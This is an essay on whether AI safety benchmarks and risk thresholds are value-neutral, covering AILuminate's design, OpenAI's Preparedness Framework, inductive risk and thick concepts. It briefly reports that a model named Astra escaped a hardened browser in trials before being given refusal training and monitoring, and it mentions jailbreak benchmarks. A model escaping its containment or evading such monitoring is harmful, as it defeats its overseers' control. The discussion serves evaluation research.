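# Value-neutrality claims in AI safety benchmarks and risk criteria

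## Safety benchmarks, risk thresholds and the claim that they are neutral

AI developers, their customers and governments need to judge whether an AI system is safe enough to release, buy or permit. Two of the tools they rely on most are the safety benchmark and the capability threshold. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare how safely AI systems behave. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards. Developers use it instead of estimating risk directly, because testing what a model can do is far easier than working out how likely a catastrophe is. Both tools give results that look like instrument readings, such as a grade, a percentage or whether a level has been reached.

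A neutrality claim is a statement or implication that a safety benchmark or risk threshold reflects no one's moral or political values. Critics argue that these tools contain value judgments, that the values belong mostly to powerful groups, and that calling the tools objective hides this. Many of these critics draw on feminist philosophy of science, which studies how gender and social power shape what counts as knowledge.

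### How people build a safety benchmark

Suppose a team wants to test chatbots for a public library. It chooses two harms, dangerous advice about medicines and insults to ethnic or religious groups, and writes 50 prompts for each. It sends the prompts to two chatbots, A and B, and has three raters label every answer safe or unsafe, with the majority deciding. Chatbot A gives 2 unsafe answers about medicines and 12 insults, while B gives 8 and 4. The team counts each unsafe answer as one failure, which gives A a total of 14 and B a total of 12, so it rates B as safer.

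The team could have chosen differently at every step. The table changes one choice at a time.

| Step | The team's choice | Another choice | A's failures | B's failures | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the harms | Medicines and insults | Medicines only | 2 of 50 | 8 of 50 | A |
| Write the items | Blunt requests for insults | Half reworded as requests for jokes, which catch B five more times | 14 | 17 | A |
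| Collect labels | Two raters of three suffice | All three must agree, and five of A's insults had a dissenter | 9 | 12 | A |
| Choose a scoring rule | Every failure counts once | A medicine failure counts three times | 18 | 28 | A |
| Combine the scores | Add everything up | Take the worse of the two categories | 12 of 50 | 8 of 50 | B |

Only the last change leaves B ahead. None of the alternatives is a mistake. Facts could help the team decide on some of them (library records might show how often people ask for jokes), but the team cannot learn from any data about chatbots whether a wrong dosage is three times as bad as a slur.

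Real benchmarks have the same structure. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, is a good example because its makers documented it so fully. The paper *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that a working group chose 12 categories of hazard by consensus, from violent crimes to defamation. Anyone could join the group, though most members were researchers and engineers. The test format led MLCommons to leave bias out of the benchmark's definition of safety, because each test consists of one prompt and one reply, and MLCommons says bias shows up only over longer or repeated interactions.

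Three contractors then supplied the prompts, 1,000 per hazard for the official test and another 1,000 per hazard for practice. They wrote them to represent two imagined users who are not expert attackers, one who asks for dangerous things outright and one who knows a few tricks.

MLCommons labels answers with a panel of language models, some of which it trained on human judgments. Three people rated each answer, and a simple majority decided the rating. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, the raters checked whether an answer carried a disclaimer and ignored whether it was true. Under that rule, an answer that gives a wrong dosage passes if it includes a disclaimer, while one that gives a correct polling time fails if it doesn't.

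The scoring rule is pass or fail, and a system's score *S* is the percentage of its answers that fail. Since every hazard has the same number of prompts, an answer that defames a living person lowers the overall grade as much as one that helps someone build a chemical weapon. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on binary scores like this one. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the degrees they used.

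Last comes the grade. MLCommons divides a system's score by that of a reference:

*S\** = *S* (system) / *S* (reference)

Ghosh and colleagues grade a system by dividing its failure rate by that of a reference, which is the worse score of the two best-scoring models that are small (under 15 billion parameters) and fairly open. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". Only "Excellent" has an absolute bar, at most 0.1% failures. So if the reference fails on 2% of prompts, a system that fails on 2.9% is "Good", but if the reference improves to 1%, the same system is only "Fair". "Good" therefore means roughly as safe as the best small open models currently available, and the rule guarantees that at least two of those models will always earn at least "Good". Ghosh and colleagues wanted grades that reflect what present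 technology can do, which is a sensible aim but a different one from deciding how many unsafe answers the public should tolerate.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by construct, the quality each was meant to measure. If two tests of the same construct work, they should rank models in much the same order. For safety constructs, the correlations were often weak, and in some cases tests that shared a format agreed better than tests that shared a construct. This is good evidence that a safety ranking depends on who designed the test, but weaker evidence that the designers' values differ, because two designers may define "refusal" differently, or one may have built a bad test, without any moral disagreement.

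### How a test result triggers a safeguard

A capability threshold starts from an event that people fear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when they appear. Under it, staff describe how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, set the level of ability at which the danger would rise meaningfully, and choose tests for that level. When a model reaches the level, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. OpenAI requires the safeguards to be in place before release at the level called High, and during development as well at the level called Critical.

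The procedure had its most serious use so far in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a model named Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls. In further testing, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, staff built a new test from 20 recent ones. In expert-led trials, Astra also broke out of a hardened web browser using previously unknown flaws. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to be rated Critical. By then OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests and added monitoring that can stop it mid-task, and it judged the remaining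 risk low enough for release.

OpenAI also made choices about its risk thresholds before anyone ran a test. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must be new compared with what people could do with existing tools, such as those of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes slow harms that people could still remedy, whatever their size. The final decision takes judgment too, since one of the two routes to Critical requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" and someone must decide how many systems that means.

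The company can also change the rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Such documents have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's equivalent policy.

### What neutrality claims look like

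Writers rarely state outright that a safety criterion reflects nobody's values. They tend to imply it with words such as "scientific" or "objectively". In its launch text for AILuminate, a benchmark for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, MLCommons offered companies "a scientific, independent analysis of LLM risk" (reproduced in insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). Ghosh and colleagues tell organisations that the benchmark lets them "objectively evaluate" their current systems. The claim is milder in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies. The institute calls itself "an independent nonprofit" but states its goal of reducing large-scale risks in the same sentence.

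All three can be read charitably. "Independent" may mean only that no AI developer controls the result, and "objective" only that anyone who repeats the test will get about the same answer. Both could be true of a test full of value judgments. The critics must therefore be objecting that readers take the words to mean more than this. That seems likely, but the wording alone can't show how readers interpret it.

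Ghosh and colleagues, who made AILuminate, are also franker than its launch text. Their section on limitations discloses that the prompts and the guidelines for raters were written "in alignment with US cultural norms", and that the process had no public comment period. But a disclosure like this is not attached to the grade itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual survey, lists among its main findings that several leading models earned "Very Good" or "Good" on AILuminate, but the finding doesn't mention whose norms the grades express.

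Other authors state their values openly. AIR 2024 draws its list of harms from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, and Yu and colleagues cite it as a benchmark that makes clear whose values define harm. OpenAI notes alongside its definition of severe harm that it is "choosing to set a high bar". The charge of false neutrality therefore applies to some benchmarks and risk thresholds, but not to all of them.

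### Four claims that come apart

The critics' case contains four claims, which friends and opponents alike tend to treat as one.

The value claim is that evidence alone cannot settle safety criteria, so they also depend on someone's values. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, defend a version of this claim for machine-learning benchmarks in general by comparing them with IQ tests. They argue that values enter when researchers decide which tasks matter enough to include and which standard of validity to favour, and again when a popular benchmark and the models that do well on it reinforce each other. They consider value-neutral benchmarks "neither possible nor desirable". They define ethical values broadly, as considerations about which actions or outcomes are more worth having. The claim is hard to deny on that definition, since even the library team's decision to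 count a medicine failure three times would involve ethical values. It is also fairly modest, because it leaves open whose values these are and whether their influence is a problem.

The dominance claim adds that the values are mainly those of groups with more power. The concealment claim is that presenting the criteria as neutral hides those values from the people affected. Deshmukh (2026), in *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, has this in mind when she warns that isolated tests, each with its own metric, can give "a false sense of objectivity". Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, asks for evaluation that reveals its assumptions. Finally, the remedy claim is that participation by affected people, together with contestability, would produce better or more legitimate criteria. Contestability here means their practical ability to challenge a criterion, get an answer and have it changed.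 Yu and colleagues lean towards this claim when they call for democratic processes that involve the communities that AI systems affect.

Any of these claims can be true while the next is false. For example, child sexual exploitation is one of AILuminate's 12 hazards. Calling such material unacceptable is a value judgment, so the value claim is true in this case. But the dominance claim is false, because almost everyone shares that judgment, whether or not they are powerful.

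Powerful people can also declare their values openly. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, around five named values, including harm minimisation and human agency. One very rich company chose these values and published them, so it exercised its dominance openly.

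The fact that someone hid a value judgment does not show that public participation is the right remedy. If the library team had kept quiet about its factor of three, it could end the concealment by publishing the number and its reasons, without giving the public a say in the choice. Participation might still be the right remedy, but a public meeting might draw only a few well-organised groups and settle on a worse number.

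### Who the dominant group is

Critics who make the dominance claim disagree about which group is dominant. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, writes that frontier developers, government safety institutes and research nonprofits now decide which risks get benchmarked. Silva sees the AI safety community behind these institutions, a network of researchers with a shared concern about catastrophic risk and overlapping sources of money. Silva sees this community as resting on an idea of the human being that the theorist Sylvia Wynter calls Man: white, wealthy, Western and male. Deshmukh, writing for an Indian think tank, points to American firms, universities and standards bodies. She adds that China wants to embed its own values in its open AI systems, so a country in Africa or Latin America may face two dominant powers. Feminist critics often mean men, while conservatives mean developers whose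 politics lean progressive.

These groups lead to opposite expectations about safety criteria, even though an engineer at a Californian laboratory could belong to all of them. Silva expects the criteria to leave out racial discrimination, while someone who thinks progressive developers are in charge expects them to give discrimination and offensive speech too much weight. AILuminate gives some support to both expectations, because its list of hazards includes hate but not bias.

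"Dominant" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the people who write a criterion, those whose values it matches, or those who gain from it, and these may be different groups. Ghosh and colleagues describe the team that wrote AILuminate's prompts and guidelines as global and multilingual, but the norms it followed as American. Counting the team's nationalities would therefore reveal little of the dominance that a reader might find in the guidelines.

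## How the cost of error brings values into a safety verdict

The claim that safety testing involves values would be of little interest if values affected only the choice of what to test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, most philosophers of science accept that moral and political values influence which problems scientists study and how other people apply the results. They disagree about the role of these values in gathering evidence and deciding whether it supports a hypothesis. The value-free ideal is the view that moral and political values should play no part in either activity.

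Defenders of the ideal accept epistemic values, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity, which scientists take as signs that a theory is true. They accept the value judgment of someone who gives up some accuracy for a simpler curve when fitting data, but not that of someone who chooses a curve because it suits a sponsor. The philosopher Helen Longino doubts that epistemic values can be separated so cleanly from other values, since she thinks even a preference for simplicity can bring in political assumptions. Most of the argument below assumes that they can.

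There are good reasons to want to keep moral and political values out of scientific findings. Soviet authorities sentenced the biologist Nikolai Vavilov to death because his theories of heredity did not match Marxist-Leninist ideology, and he died in prison. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, also argues on democratic grounds that because governments act on scientific findings, scientists who build their moral views into them leave a few experts setting goals that elected bodies should set. His worry applies with some force to benchmarks, because many officials and buyers who rely on them can't test AI systems themselves.

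Much criticism of benchmarks is compatible with the ideal of value-neutrality. Defenders of the ideal accept that values guide the choice of research problems, and MLCommons was arguably making such a choice when it selected AILuminate's 12 hazards. To refute the defenders, a critic has to show that values influence the verdict itself, when testers decide that an answer is unsafe or that a model is safe enough.

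### The argument from inductive risk

The classic attempt is by Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He thought it far too weak to point out that scientists choose their problems or have prejudices, because an opponent can reply that good scientists keep such things out of their methods. His own argument is about the methods. Restated for a safety test, it runs:

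1. Testers accept or reject hypotheses, such as "this model is safe enough to release".
2. No amount of evidence makes such a hypothesis certain, so testers have to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is a moral question.

Testers therefore make moral judgments during testing, not only before or after it. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Anyone would demand stronger evidence before passing the drug. He thought the point held for all of science, including routine statistics. Researchers who test at the common 5% level accept one false alarm in twenty when there is nothing to find. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook whose author admits that such levels became established without any rigid theoretical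 justification.

Philosophers now call this inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one, and the harm that follows from each error. With a fixed amount of evidence, a tester can usually reduce one error only by increasing the other. Suppose safe models fail 2% of prompts and dangerous ones 5%, and a laboratory tries each model on 100 prompts. If it passes models with up to four failures, it wrongly holds back about 5% of the safe models but passes about 44% of the dangerous ones. If it allows at most two failures, it passes about 12% of the dangerous models but holds back about 32% of the safe ones. A statistician can calculate all four percentages, but choosing between the two limits requires a judgment about how much harm each error does.

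Rudner placed the value judgment at the end of an inquiry, where a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas (2007) restates an argument she first published in 2000, that value judgments also enter much earlier. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Researchers gave rats different doses and after two years examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three groups of experts re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. A pathologist who calls a doubtful slide cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and may cause needless regulation, while one who calls it healthy makes dioxin look safer. Officials in Maine used an industry-sponsored re-reading to weaken the state's water standards.

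A rater deciding whether a chatbot's answer is unsafe is in much the same position as the pathologist. The rule for doubtful answers matters too. If one objection among AILuminate's three raters were enough to fail an answer, fewer dangerous answers would pass, but more harmless ones would fail.

Rudner held that scientists cannot avoid value judgments, but Betz notes that a scientist could settle a doubtful case by rolling a die, and it is hard to tell which moral view that would express. Douglas argues instead that it would be irresponsible for scientists to ignore the consequences of their mistakes, since everyone else has to consider the foreseeable harm from theirs. Emergency doctors, for example, accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence a scientist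 demands, but never to take the place of evidence. Under that limit, a tester who dislikes a company may not count its model's harmless answers as failures.

### A cut-off for releasing a model

A small calculation makes the dependence on costs exact. Suppose a model is dangerous with probability *p*. Holding back a model that is in fact safe costs *D*, perhaps in benefits that patients or customers miss, and releasing a dangerous one costs *M*. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of holding back is then (1 − *p*)*D*, and the expected cost of releasing is *pM*. Holding back is cheaper when

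*p* > *D* / (*D* + *M*)

The table sets *D* at 1 and *p* at 0.05 and changes only *M*.

| Cost of releasing a dangerous model (*M*) | Cut-off for *p* | Expected cost of holding back | Expected cost of releasing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Release |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 4.95 | Hold back |
| 9.9 (the 99 counted at a tenth) | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Release |

Two people could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about releasing it, because one puts *M* at 9 and the other at 99. The last row represents someone who accepts that the harm amounts to 99 but gives the losses of the group that bears it a tenth of their full weight. Such a discount could arise without anyone stating it, for example because the people at risk live in another country and no one involved in the decision tried very hard to estimate what they would lose.

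Discounting a group's losses changes the verdict only if the discount is steep and the harm is concentrated in that group. With *p* at 0.05, the verdict changes once *M* drops below 19. If the group bore half of the losses, counting them at a tenth of their value would lower *M* to about 54, and the developer should still hold the model back. The group would have to bear roughly 90% of the losses for the same discount to change the verdict.

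An outsider could also use the formula to work out the value judgment behind a known cut-off. Anyone prepared to release a model at *p* = 0.05 is treating a dangerous release as at most 19 times as bad as holding back a safe model, even if they have never thought of it that way.

This reasoning assumes that people should minimize expected loss. Under a more cautious rule, called minimax, they would choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which means holding back every model whose *M* exceeds *D*, however small *p* is. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, considers minimax far too pessimistic as a general policy. He concedes, though, that maximum caution is sometimes right and that nobody has a good account of when, so choosing the rule also takes judgment.

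### What benchmarks record about probability and severity

To use the formula, a decision-maker needs an estimate of *p* and some idea of *M*. Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks suggests that most benchmarks provide neither. The reviewers included benchmarks that aim to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and coded them on what kinds of risk the designers set out to detect, how they quantified risk and harm, and how they connected their measurements to the world.

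Binary scores, which 79% of the benchmarks rely on, give every failure the same weight. Of the 36 benchmarks that distinguish levels of severity, 14 have a principled justification for them, drawn from earlier research, industry standards or AI companies' usage policies. The other 22 use the designers' own judgment or labels from a language model, or give no reason. Even for the 14, the standard of justification is fairly low, since a company's usage policy may itself be an unexplained value judgment. A designer may use binary scores because they are much easier to produce, without believing that all harms are equally bad, but anyone who compares two totals and picks the lower acts as if they were.

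Designers often present a failure rate as *p*, the probability of unsafe behaviour. Yu and colleagues object that it is only a frequency within a particular set of prompts. The danger in practice also depends on how often real users send similar prompts. When the reviewers combined failure rates with estimates of real use, systems with similar scores could differ about tenfold in implied risk.

The reviewers also sorted the benchmarks by how well people understand the risks involved and whether they are looking out for them.

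| Kind of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Understood, and testers look for it | A fixed list of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards | 170 |
| Expected but not yet well understood | An automated search for new jailbreaks | 33 |
| Documented elsewhere, but rarely part of safety tests | A system meeting data unlike its training data | 5 |
| Unforeseen | Several AI agents starting to follow one another like a herd | 2 |

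Close calls can't explain a ratio of 170 to 2, though some of these assignments must have been close. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state their own blind spots. A model could therefore have a very low failure rate on a typical benchmark and still have a substantial *p*, if the danger comes from something the designers did not think to test. And 68% of the benchmarks test a single prompt and reply at a time, so they would miss a danger that develops over a conversation.

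### Leaving the decision to other people

Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let others decide what to do. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The evidence might satisfy a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey but not a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. Since no single verdict suits them both, on his view the scientist should give them the probability and let each weigh it against how bad a mistake would be.

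This is a strong argument against pass/fail grades, since a hospital and a games company have very different things to lose. The library team from the earlier example could follow Jeffrey's advice by publishing separate counts of each chatbot's bad medical answers and insults. Each library could then decide how much worse a wrong dosage is than a slur.

Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.05 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.05, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey responds that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he admits that the objection is weighty. Douglas adds a practical difficulty. Researchers who study causes of death often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers. Nobody knows exactly how unreliable they are, so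 the researchers can't include that uncertainty in their final figures.

The same problem remains when the library team publishes its counts, which already reflect some value judgments because its raters had to decide which doubtful answers were insults. Still, Jeffrey is right about more of the problem than Rudner allowed, because under his approach the testers would no longer choose the weights and the cut-off, the choices that changed the verdict in both worked examples.

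His proposal does require an audience that will accept numbers. Steele revives Rudner's conclusion in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, partly by examining the form in which scientists must communicate their results. If a government office will consider only the five AILuminate grades, someone has to turn a failure rate into one of them. The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested that scientists who do this by following their profession's fixed standards make no moral choice of their own. That seems true of an MLCommons employee who calculates a grade from the published rule. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing Levi, value judgments may be implicit in how a community sets its standards, and somebody at MLCommons had to decide where each grade begins.

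### Hedged claims

Betz agrees with Jeffrey that scientists needn't give plain verdicts, but he doesn't think they need to give probabilities either. He thinks they can weaken a claim until it is practically certain, by giving a range, saying only that an outcome is possible, or putting their assumptions into the claim itself ("if these error rates are acceptable, the model passes"). A claim meets his standard if it is as certain as the facts everyone relies on, such as that coal burns. People could in principle be wrong about coal, but nobody making a decision needs to worry about that.

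His example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its report authors. The guidance distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the lowest, authors may simply report that scientists understand a process poorly, and at the highest they give a full probability distribution.

A benchmark result can be stated as the kind of hedged claim Betz has in mind. For example, MLCommons could report that a particular panel of language models judged that a system failed on 2% of a set of prompts written to American norms. That claim would be almost as certain as the fact that coal burns. Hedged claims can also guide serious decisions. OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and it paused some of its work for that reason.

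In the Astra case, OpenAI made a value judgment when it decided that failing to rule out a danger was reason enough to pause, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the model is safe. Betz can accept this, since he wants decision-makers to choose how much risk to take. But somebody also had to decide how unlikely a danger must be before it counts as ruled out, and that decision is part of the technical finding. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* makes a related objection, that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims.

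Weak claims can also be useless. "This model may be dangerous" is true of almost any capable model, so it doesn't help anyone choose between two of them. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* argues that scientists should hedge when a plain claim would depend on standards of evaluation that are not widely shared, because a scientific claim may help to justify public policy only if it rests on shared standards. On that principle, MLCommons could call child sexual exploitation material unsafe without qualification, but it should say whose norms it is using when it calls a joke hateful.

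### Objectivity and the limits of evidence

The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene accepts that scientists can't avoid these value judgments but denies that they threaten objectivity, by which he means freedom from distortion by the observer. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. None of them put the chance above about one in three million, which would have been low enough for almost any other purpose, but they wanted stronger evidence because the whole planet was at stake. Their moral concern made them more careful about the facts. He thinks it can only have this effect, because scientists won't accept a poorly supported hypothesis just because it would be useful.

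That last step fails for a pass/fail test, because a tester who demands more evidence that a model is safe demands less evidence that it is dangerous. Values can also lower the amount of evidence needed to call a model safe. With *M* at 99, a developer should be 99% sure that a model is safe before releasing it, but the discount lowers this to about 91% without anyone distorting the data. Hoyningen-Huene could reply that a profession's normal standards set a floor. AI safety testing doesn't have much of a floor so far, since Yu and colleagues found that only 38% of benchmarks base their definitions or measures on an established framework, external regulation, or social standards.

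In *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal*, Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht (2023) defend the value-free ideal. They argue that an ideal describes excellence with respect to some goal, and that the goal here is objective knowledge. To refute the ideal, a critic would have to show that keeping moral values out does not serve that goal. In their view, Douglas shows only that scientists have to choose which error to risk because they lack money, time and laboratory animals. With enough animals, they could reduce both errors. They also suspect that the pathologists who disagreed about the rat livers differed over what they saw rather than over values. They conclude that Douglas has at most found a conflict between ideals. Similarly, dangerous experiments on people might be the best way to learn about a poison, and being immoral does not make them a worse source of knowledge.

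The cost formula partly supports them. If *p* is exactly 0 or 1, the verdict is the same for every positive *D* and *M*, so values don't affect it. More data also helps, as they claim. If the laboratory in the earlier example used 1,000 prompts and passed models with up to 33 failures, it would misjudge fewer than 1% of the safe models and fewer than 1% of the dangerous ones.

However, more prompts of the same kind won't settle whether a doubtful answer is unsafe (a word that may both describe and judge) or reveal a danger that none of them touches. A developer who must decide on a release this month can't wait for certainty either. Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht may well have saved the ideal as an account of perfect inquiry, but the value claim still holds for the safety verdicts people actually have to give.

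### Whose costs count

Even if the argument from inductive risk succeeds, it shows only that somebody's values fix the ratio of *D* to *M*, not whether those values belong to the tester, the developer, a regulator or the people in danger. Rudner's premises would be just as true if a citizens' assembly chose the ratio and printed it on every safety certificate. The argument therefore supports the value claim but not the dominance claim, which needs evidence about who makes these choices and whose losses are counted. It also does not support the concealment claim. Rudner recommended that scientists become precise about the value judgments they make, and a developer could do so by publishing its cut-off.

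According to Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht, the philosopher Stephen John goes further, proposing that scientists should not justify a finding by moral or political values that conflict with those of their audience. This rule is clear when a doctor advises one patient, but a published safety grade has many audiences with different values, and they don't include everyone it affects. The company that buys a chatbot will read the grade and may care mostly about *D*, while the people who would bear *M* may never hear of the grade.

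## Safe, harmful and toxic as terms that describe and judge

Even if a developer, a regulator and the people at risk all agreed on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one, testers would still have to decide which answers to count as unsafe. Calling an answer "long" or "French" only describes it, but calling it "unsafe" both describes it, perhaps as likely to lead to an injury, and condemns it. Philosophers call a concept that describes and evaluates at once a thick concept, and cruelty is a standard example. "Good" and "wrong" are thin because they praise or condemn with almost no description.

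Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li give open-mindedness as an example of a thick concept, one that both describes and judges. A psychologist can observe whether someone changes their mind when new evidence turns up, but "open-minded" is also a compliment. Health is a thick concept too. The World Health Organization defines it as complete well-being, and applying that definition requires some view of what makes a life go well. "Harmful" and "toxic" are also thick, and designers of safety benchmarks try to quantify both.

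The argument from inductive risk concerns how sure testers should be that an answer is unsafe. If thick concepts do cause trouble for measurement, values enter earlier, when testers decide what "unsafe" means.

### The precedent of intelligence testing

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li take much of their argument from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who examined how feminist and antiracist researchers challenged work on IQ. "Intelligent" is a term of praise that also purports to describe what people can do. Binet and Simon developed the first IQ test in 1905 to help institutions pick out pupils with learning difficulties. One modern test contains up to 15 kinds of task, such as defining words, solving visual puzzles and repeating strings of digits. Someone had to decide to include repeating digits and leave out other skills, such as calming an angry customer.

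Experts and cultures disagree about which abilities count as intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li take this as a sign that the choice depends on values, but disagreement alone is weak evidence of that. Biologists disagree about where one species ends and another begins, and ethics has little to do with it. The way researchers defend their tests is better evidence that values are involved.

A test is valid if it measures what its makers want it to measure. Researchers can check whether the tasks fit a theory of what is being measured (content validity), whether scores agree with those of accepted tests (convergent validity), or whether scores predict something outside the test (predictive validity). Defenders of IQ tests often rely on predictive validity, because scores correlate with health, education and occupation. Scores predict exam results whatever anyone's politics, but this counts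 in the test's favour only for someone who thinks exam results matter. A researcher who cared more about how well people look after each other could accept every correlation and still think the test a poor measure of intelligence.

A test can also create the pattern that seems to confirm it. If schools give high scorers better teaching, those students will do better later, and the test will appear to have predicted their success. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call this path dependence, meaning that early choices become hard to reverse.

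Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li find the same structure in machine learning. The designers of SuperGLUE, a popular language benchmark, chose eight tasks to measure progress towards "general-purpose language understanding" and decided to count them equally by averaging the scores. Researchers typically check a model on examples from the same source as its training data, which shows that a result is stable but not that it holds for data from other sources. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also count seven of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE's predecessor as matching sequences of text, and they ask how far that helped transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, to displace other designs. They don't answer the question, and transformers might well have displaced those designs anyway, so this is the least secure of their parallels.

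The benchmark HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) has been praised for being open about the value judgments behind it. Its designers chose tasks for their importance to society and described both tasks and metrics as contested social constructs.

### Technical definitions as an escape

A common response to this problem is to give up the everyday word. The intelligence researchers Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham accept that definitions of intelligence vary between and within cultures, and propose studying Spearman's *g* instead. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Researchers can calculate *g*, a statistical estimate of the hidden factor behind that shared variation, without defining intelligence.

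Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level at which abilities vary. Psychologists also study families of tasks, such as those for working memory, and have to draw those boundaries some other way. Another long-standing worry is that *g* changes with the set of tasks used to calculate it. That is an empirical question, though, and Warne and Burningham report finding *g* in 31 non-Western nations. At the most general level, using *g* to avoid value judgments may work quite well.

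Safety testers can't easily derive a technical term from a common factor in test scores, as intelligence researchers did with *g*. A common factor is informative only if scores on different tests rise and fall together, and Desai and colleagues found that model rankings from benchmarks for the same safety construct often agreed only weakly. Safety may have no equivalent of *g*, so a designer who wants a technical term will probably have to stipulate its definition.

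There is a good case for replacing terms like "unsafe" with descriptive ones. Suppose the library team stops asking whether chatbots give unsafe advice about medicines and instead counts "overdoses", defined as recommended doses above the maximum printed on the packet. A librarian who thinks adults should be free to take whatever they like will get the same count as one who wants to restrict access to medicines. Physicists similarly gave "work" a technical definition, and nobody treats it as a judgement about whose job counts as work. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li could accept much of this. They think researchers need ethical values to choose tasks and standards of validity, but should then use only epistemic values to evaluate the results. This leaves them closer to defenders of the value-free ideal than their rejection of neutral benchmarks suggests.

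People still use the score as if it measured safety in the everyday sense. Physicists can define "work" as they please because no one uses joules to judge how diligent a person is. But the library's visitors care about the overdose count only because they want to know whether the chatbot is safe. So someone has to claim that fewer overdoses means a safer chatbot, and this claim brings back the judgments that the definition removed. The claim can also be false, since a chatbot that tells everyone to stop taking their heart pills is dangerous but has an overdose count of zero.

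Whether a longer definition would solve this depends on whether a thick concept can always be split into a description and a judgment, which philosophers dispute. If it can, a careful designer could capture the descriptive part of "unsafe". Otherwise, the definition will keep failing on new cases, because people decide them partly by asking what deserves condemnation.

Either way, the reply doesn't affect the count. The team can still count correctly and argue openly for the link between overdoses and safety. This defense fails when people forget that the link needs an argument, and finding out how often that happens would require looking at how they use scores in practice.

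LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, make the stronger claim that nobody could build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. Some researchers have tested systems on moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. LaCroix and Luccioni object that these researchers overlook what philosophers use such dilemmas for and assume without argument that ethics is objective. They prefer to talk about values, because values plainly belong to someone and researchers then have to say whose they mean. The word "ethical" has almost no descriptive content for a benchmark designer to stipulate. Their argument is therefore much stronger against an ethics score than against an overdose count, with a toxicity score somewhere in between.

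### From a concept to a score

In the standard social science account of measurement, researchers start with a concept, a broad and often contested notion such as harm. They turn it into a construct by defining explicitly what they want to measure, then build an instrument to measure it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, stress that both steps rest on assumptions, which researchers ought to state and support.

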